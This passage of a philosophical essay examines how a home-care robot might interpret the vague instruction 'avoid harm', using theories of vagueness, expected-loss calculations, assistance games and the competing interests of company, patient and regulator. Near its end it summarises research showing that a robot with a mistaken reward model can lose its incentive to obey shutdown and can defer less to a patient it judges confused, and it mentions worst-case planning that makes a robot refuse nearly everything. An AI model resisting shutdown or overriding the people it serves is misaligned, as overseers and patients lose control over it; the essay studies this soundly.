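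Two legal devices return the decision to whoever wrote the rule. An agent has a duty to ask for clarification, and an American court can strike down a law for being too vague, a doctrine that He and colleagues suggest adapting for AI constitutions. A developer who applied this doctrine to "avoid harm" might send the instruction back to the company and ask for a more precise one.

The patient still has no say. Caputo objects that the values in AI systems currently come from either small groups inside the laboratories or simple majorities in polls, and that both can ignore minorities. In one experiment, Anthropic invited about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a model. A home-care version could include patients and their families. In any general poll, people with dementia would be a small minority, even though they are the ones who would hear the voice.

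## How do the specifier's interests bear on the answer?

The care company and the patient may want different things from the word "harm". She may want privacy for her letters and control over her own money, while the company may mostly want to avoid lawsuits. Interests like these can affect what the robot should do in at least four ways:

- They can be evidence of what the specifier meant.
- They can help to determine what the word means, even if nobody has thought about the case.
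- They can justify replacing the word's meaning with a sharper one.
- They can set the cost of acting on the wrong reading.

### Evidence of what the company meant

Inverse reward design already used interests as evidence, because it assumed that designers tend to write rewards that get them what they want. Suppose the robot learns that the company promises privacy in its contracts and would lose its licence over a leak. If these facts are four times as probable on B or C as on A, the weights of 8, 2 and 1 become 8, 8 and 4. The probability that showing the letter is harm rises from 3/11 to 3/5.

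Inferring meaning from interests works best for someone like the founder, who chose her words for a purpose. Even then, what would benefit a company can differ from what it meant. Reading A might suit the company's accountants, because a force sensor is cheap and leaves a clear record, although the founder meant C. The inference is also limited because, as Hart points out, aims stay indefinite until a case comes up. The robot could learn everything about the interests of the company with the brochure and still find that the company had no earlier meaning for those interests to reveal.

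### Interests that help to fix the meaning

One repair to Lewis's theory was to measure definitions in a language people already speak rather than in the language of physics. *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference* (Williams, 2010) calls this *parochial eligibility* and defends it. On this view, a meaning can be eligible because a community has a word for it.

Ordinary English would be a poor choice of language because it contains the word "refers", which would make the account of reference circular. It would also yield only the answer that "harm" means harm. Williams therefore proposes a cleaned-up English, which omits confused terms and words like "refers", and adds words for neighbouring properties such as slightly bluer shades of green. An improved English would also separate the two quantities that Newton's "mass" conflated. If rest mass proved the more useful of the two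 in explanations, it would become the magnet.

People who set out to improve the word "harm" might not agree on what they want it to do, whereas physicists roughly agree on what they want a concept of mass to do. An insurer could want a precise word for bodily injury, and a disability campaigner could want one for setbacks that people did not consent to. Parochial eligibility would then favour different readings of "harm" depending on whose improvements we adopted.

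Williams accepts that the choice of language is partly a convention, like the side of the road people drive on. Left and right both work, though a rule that switched sides at midday would be worse than either. He grants that a sceptic could complain that his standard simply "enthroned the properties we happened to be interested in". But he denies that this leaves words without determinate meanings, because once we have settled on a notion of reference, there are facts about what each word refers to. The interests that matter also belong to the community whose language supplies the measure, so a company couldn't change what "harm" means just by wanting something different.

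Delia Graff, who later published as Delia Graff Fara, gives interests a more direct role. In *Shifting Sands* (2000), she argues that a car is expensive if it costs significantly more than some norm, and that whether a difference is significant depends on our interests as well as on its size. In one of her examples, a child watching her make coffee points out that a few grains have fallen from the scoop. The amounts before and after the spill are different, but they are the same for present purposes because replacing the grains would be more trouble than it was worth. When two live options are the same for present purposes, a vague word applies to both or to neither.

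We could analyse "harmful" in a similar way, as doing significantly more damage than some norm. Suppose the robot can run the patient's bath at 40.0 or 40.1 degrees. For most people, nothing would justify the effort of distinguishing the two temperatures, so either both are harmful or neither is. For a patient with very fragile skin, the difference might matter, and the boundary could fall between them. Scalding would still be harm even if the company began to care more about quick baths, because Graff also requires a word to keep its clear cases.

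Graff's account suits the temperature of the bath better than the choice among A, B and C, which concern different kinds of damage. It also leaves open whose interests count. Graff says any use of "significant" raises the question "significant to whom?", but she mostly sets it aside. The patient's interests seem the obvious ones to consider for the bath, but her heirs might dispute that choice for a gift of money.

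Graff thinks there is always a fact about where the boundary lies, even though we can't find it. Her example is an art collector who keeps purely red paintings in one room and purely orange ones in another. Someone gives the collector a painted spectrum from red to orange, and she cuts it in two. Graff suggests that if the collector cuts without thinking, she will probably cut in the right place. Stalnaker (2018), in *Diagnosing Sorites arguments*, agrees that applying a word correctly can be partly a matter of decision, but doubts that anything would fix where red ended if the collector hung the whole painting in the corridor instead. The company with the brochure has never had to decide where the boundary lies for gifts of money.

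### Choosing a sharper meaning

Sometimes it is more useful to ask how to treat a case than what a word already means. Williams's *Vagueness as Indecision* discusses a meringue recipe that tells the cook to add sugar when the egg whites are just stiff. If adding the sugar now would make excellent meringues, it would be perverse to worry whether the egg whites are *really* just stiff. Similarly, an apple-sorting plant can decide which apples count as large.

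Williams argues that a local rule settles less when more is at stake. He imagines a criminal who splits into two people, each with some claim to be the original. Wales might punish whichever of them the police caught first, while Scotland punished the one who most resembled the original. Even if everyone in each country accepted its rule, we could still ask whether it was right to imprison the person it picked out. "Harm" is closer to this case than to the apples, so a company's established practice wouldn't settle how its robot should treat a patient.

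The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called deliberately replacing an unclear concept with a better one *explication*. For example, a nurse might replace "too hot" with "above 40 degrees". The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to do its job, more exact, and more fruitful. Carnap also wanted it to be simple, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, simplicity matters only once the other requirements are met, whereas a robot that starts with a simplicity prior considers simplicity first.

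De Benedetto (2023) emphasises that how exact the concept needs to be depends on the task. A company whose robots never handle money doesn't need a definition of "harm" that covers gifts. Brun (2015) separates explication, which serves theoretical purposes, from re-engineering concepts for other purposes. The company's task is mostly practical, so it is closer to what Sally Haslanger calls *ameliorative* analysis, which means working out what way of using a word would best serve our legitimate purposes. The aim isn't to discover what people meant all along, so the company could adopt C because it protects patients well, while admitting that nobody there had C in mind when the employee copied the brochure.

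Williams considers reuniting the two projects by treating the morally or politically best meaning as a reference magnet. "Harm" would then already refer to whatever it would be best for us to count as harm. The robot would need to work out what is best before it could know what its instruction meant, which is hardly easier than the original problem.

The company can also decide a case without redefining "harm". *Vagueness, interpretation, and the law* (2009) argues that when a law is vague, an official need only apply it to the case at hand and can leave its meaning unchanged. The company might likewise forbid the husband's voice tonight and say nothing about comforting lies in general, though that would still be a new instruction.

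### The cost of a wrong reading

Even if the specifier's interests had no effect on what "harm" means, they could change what the robot should do. In *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, Silk argues that a theory of vagueness has fewer consequences for legal practice than people often think, partly because what words mean is a separate question from how judges should interpret them. Similarly, the probability that something is harm doesn't determine what a robot should do about it.

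In the letter example, the robot's original weights give a 3/11 probability that showing the letter to the neighbour is harm. Needlessly refusing a friendly neighbour also causes some loss. The expected loss of each option is the probability that it is a mistake multiplied by the loss if it is.

| Option | Probability that it is a mistake | Expected cost if both mistakes cost 1 | Expected cost if wrongful disclosure costs 5 |
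|---|---|---|---|
| Show the letter | 3/11 | 3/11 | 15/11 |
| Keep it private | 8/11 | 8/11 | 8/11 |

If both mistakes are equally bad, the robot should show the letter. If wrongful disclosure is five times as bad as wrongful refusal, it should keep the letter private, although it has learned nothing new about what "harm" means. The answer changes when wrongful disclosure is more than 8/3, or about 2.7, times as bad.

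This differs from planning for the worst case, which led the robot to refuse nearly everything. The robot assigns a probability of 8/11 to the injection being harm. But if wrongly withholding it carries a loss of 3 and wrongly giving it a loss of 1, the expected loss is 9/11 for withholding and 8/11 for giving, so the robot gives the patient her injection.

The calculation assumes that "harm" has a correct reading, which may be false for the company with the brochure. Even without one, showing the letter could embarrass the patient, and the robot could weigh that directly. But then it would be using its own estimate of what is good for her, and the word "harm" would have little effect on its decision. The company might want that, or it might have given the robot an instruction precisely so that it would make fewer such judgements.

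### Does the prior come back?

We have told the robot that wrongful disclosure carries a penalty of 5. In practice it would have to infer the penalty, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want. The robot therefore needs a prior over people's interests, and the original problem seems to arise again for that prior.

Suppose the robot's prior puts the loss from a wrongful disclosure at either 1 or 5, independently of which reading is correct. If it gives each value a probability of 1/2, the expected loss from a wrongful disclosure is 3. Showing the letter then has an expected loss of 9/11, and the robot keeps it private. If it gives the higher value a probability of only 1/3, the expected loss from showing the letter falls to 7/11 and the robot shows it, so the prior does decide what happens.

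Inferring interests requires assumptions, as the objection says, but the objection applies only when someone has to find out what the interests are. If interests help to fix the meaning of "harm", as they do on Graff's account, they can do so whether or not the robot knows about them.

The robot can also reduce the problem by looking for evidence of people's interests in the company's insurance policies, patients' complaints, and how much people pay for curtains and locks. It can learn from this evidence only if it assumes that people are reasonably good at getting what they want. That assumption is easier to defend for a company that has renewed the same insurance policy for ten years than for a patient who has just grabbed a hot pan.

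The robot also doesn't need an exact cost. In the example, it should keep the letter private whenever the higher cost has a probability above 5/12, or about 42%. Two people with quite different views about how much privacy matters could both be above that threshold.

Two robots can choose the same action even when they assign different probabilities to the possible meanings of "harm". The second engineering team's robot gave the letter a 10/11 probability of being harm, because its description language favoured B. If wrongful disclosure carries a loss of 5, both robots keep the letter private. If the loss from wrongly withholding the injection is three times the loss from wrongly giving it, both robots give it. In both cases, each robot's probabilities for the meaning of "harm" stay the same.

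The money case is harder. The first robot assigns a probability of 2/11 to sending it being harm, and the second assigns 8/11. Both send it only if wrongly refusing is more than 8/3 times as bad as wrongly sending it, and both refuse only if it is less than 2/9 as bad. Between those ratios, the first robot sends the money and the second refuses. So if the two mistakes are about equally bad, the choice of prior still decides whether the robot sends the money.

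### Asking and deferring

The robot could ask the company about the letter, and asking is often better than relying on either prior. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this as what researchers now call an *assistance game*. A person and a robot share a reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a prior and learns from what the person says and does. It has a reason to ask when the answer could lead it to a better action.

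Suppose wrongful disclosure carries a loss of 5 and wrongful refusal a loss of 1. Without asking, the robot does best to keep the letter private, for an expected loss of 8/11, or about 0.73. If a phone call always produces the right answer and carries a loss of 0.5 in time and annoyance, the robot should call. If both mistakes carry a loss of 1, the robot can show the letter at an expected loss of 3/11, or about 0.27, so it shouldn't call.

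A bad prior can stop the robot from asking. If the robot were 99% sure of A, showing the letter would have an expected loss of 0.05 even with the higher stakes. It would show the letter without calling, although the founder would have told it not to. If it gave B and C zero probability, even her answer wouldn't help, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. The robot would conclude that she had made a mistake.

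The same problem affects whether a robot lets people stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot uncertain about what a person wants has a reason to let her switch it off if she is rational, because her decision is evidence of what she wants. That reason weakens as the robot becomes more certain or she becomes more likely to make mistakes. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) gives examples in which errors in the robot's model of the possible rewards remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. This is a particular problem for a patient with dementia, because the robot has less reason to defer to her the more confused she seems, and the robot itself judges how confused she is.

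Until recently, researchers had mostly studied assistance games in very simple settings. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues scaled them up in *AssistanceZero* (2025), using the building game Minecraft. Their assistant helped people build houses without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses they had in mind. It planned while uncertain about this, and people needed significantly fewer actions to finish with its help.

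That is encouraging for the founder, who also has a definite goal that the robot can't see, but less so for the company with the brochure. An assistance game assumes that the person already knows the reward well enough to act on it, whereas this company would have to decide what it wanted during the telephone call. If it changed its answer the following week, the robot would treat one of the answers as a mistake about a fixed goal, although the company might have reconsidered. A better model would let the robot record who made each decision and let whoever made it revise it.

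### Whose interests count?

The standard game includes only one person, but the care robot has a company that instructs it, a patient who lives with it, and perhaps a regulator who licenses it. Each could have good reasons to prefer a different reading of "avoid harm".

| Who | Preferred reading | Why | Showing the letter | Sending the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | A | Sensors can record injuries, and the company answers for fewer things | not harm | not harm |
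| Regulator | B | It can compare patients' health and savings across many homes | harm | harm |
| Patient | C | It protects her privacy and her right to decide | harm | not harm |

These preferences depend on circumstances. A company that feared lawsuits from disappointed heirs might choose B. A patient who knew she became confused in the evenings might also choose B to protect her savings from callers with a convincing story.

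Even if they all agreed on the probabilities, they might disagree about how bad each mistake would be. Suppose everyone accepts that sending the money has a 2/11 chance of being harm. The company assigns a loss of 10 to a wrongful gift, because the company would end up in court, and a loss of 1 to a wrongful refusal. Sending then has an expected loss of 20/11 and refusing has 9/11, so the robot should refuse. The patient assigns a loss of 1 to a wrongful gift and 3 to a wrongful refusal, because she hates having a machine control her money. Sending then has an expected loss of 2/11 and refusing has 27/11, so the robot should send the money. A robot that reports only its probability of harm would hide this disagreement.

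There is a reasonable case for letting the company decide. It gave the instruction, so it has the best claim to say what it meant. It can be consistent across thousands of homes, and courts can hold it responsible if it decides badly. It may also know more than a patient does about how falls and scalds happen. And if anyone in the house could reinterpret the instruction, a dishonest neighbour could persuade the robot that showing him the patient's bank statements was harmless.

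The case against is that the company could choose A to save money while the patient lives with most of the consequences. She may also have accepted the robot because she read in the brochure that it avoids harm, in which case she relied on the ordinary sense of the word, not the company's private definition. Contract law addresses a similar problem, and courts often read an unclear term in a standard contract against the party that wrote it. The company's expertise is also limited, since it knows more than the patient about boilers but less about her letters.

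The case for the company is strongest when the question is what its instruction meant. The patient's wishes can help answer that, but only because the company presumably had them in mind. This doesn't entitle the company to choose the sharper meaning or set the costs. A founder who had always meant A would be right about her own instruction, but the patient could still reasonably object to a robot that showed her letters to the neighbours.

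A regulator could therefore set minimum protections, such as privacy for letters, and let the company choose among readings that respect them. The patient could decide about her own money and correspondence while she is able to, and say in advance who should decide when she isn't. This would settle what to do about the letter and probably about most gifts. It would help less with her husband's voice if she welcomed it in the afternoon and was frightened by it in the evening, because someone would still have to decide which reaction should count.
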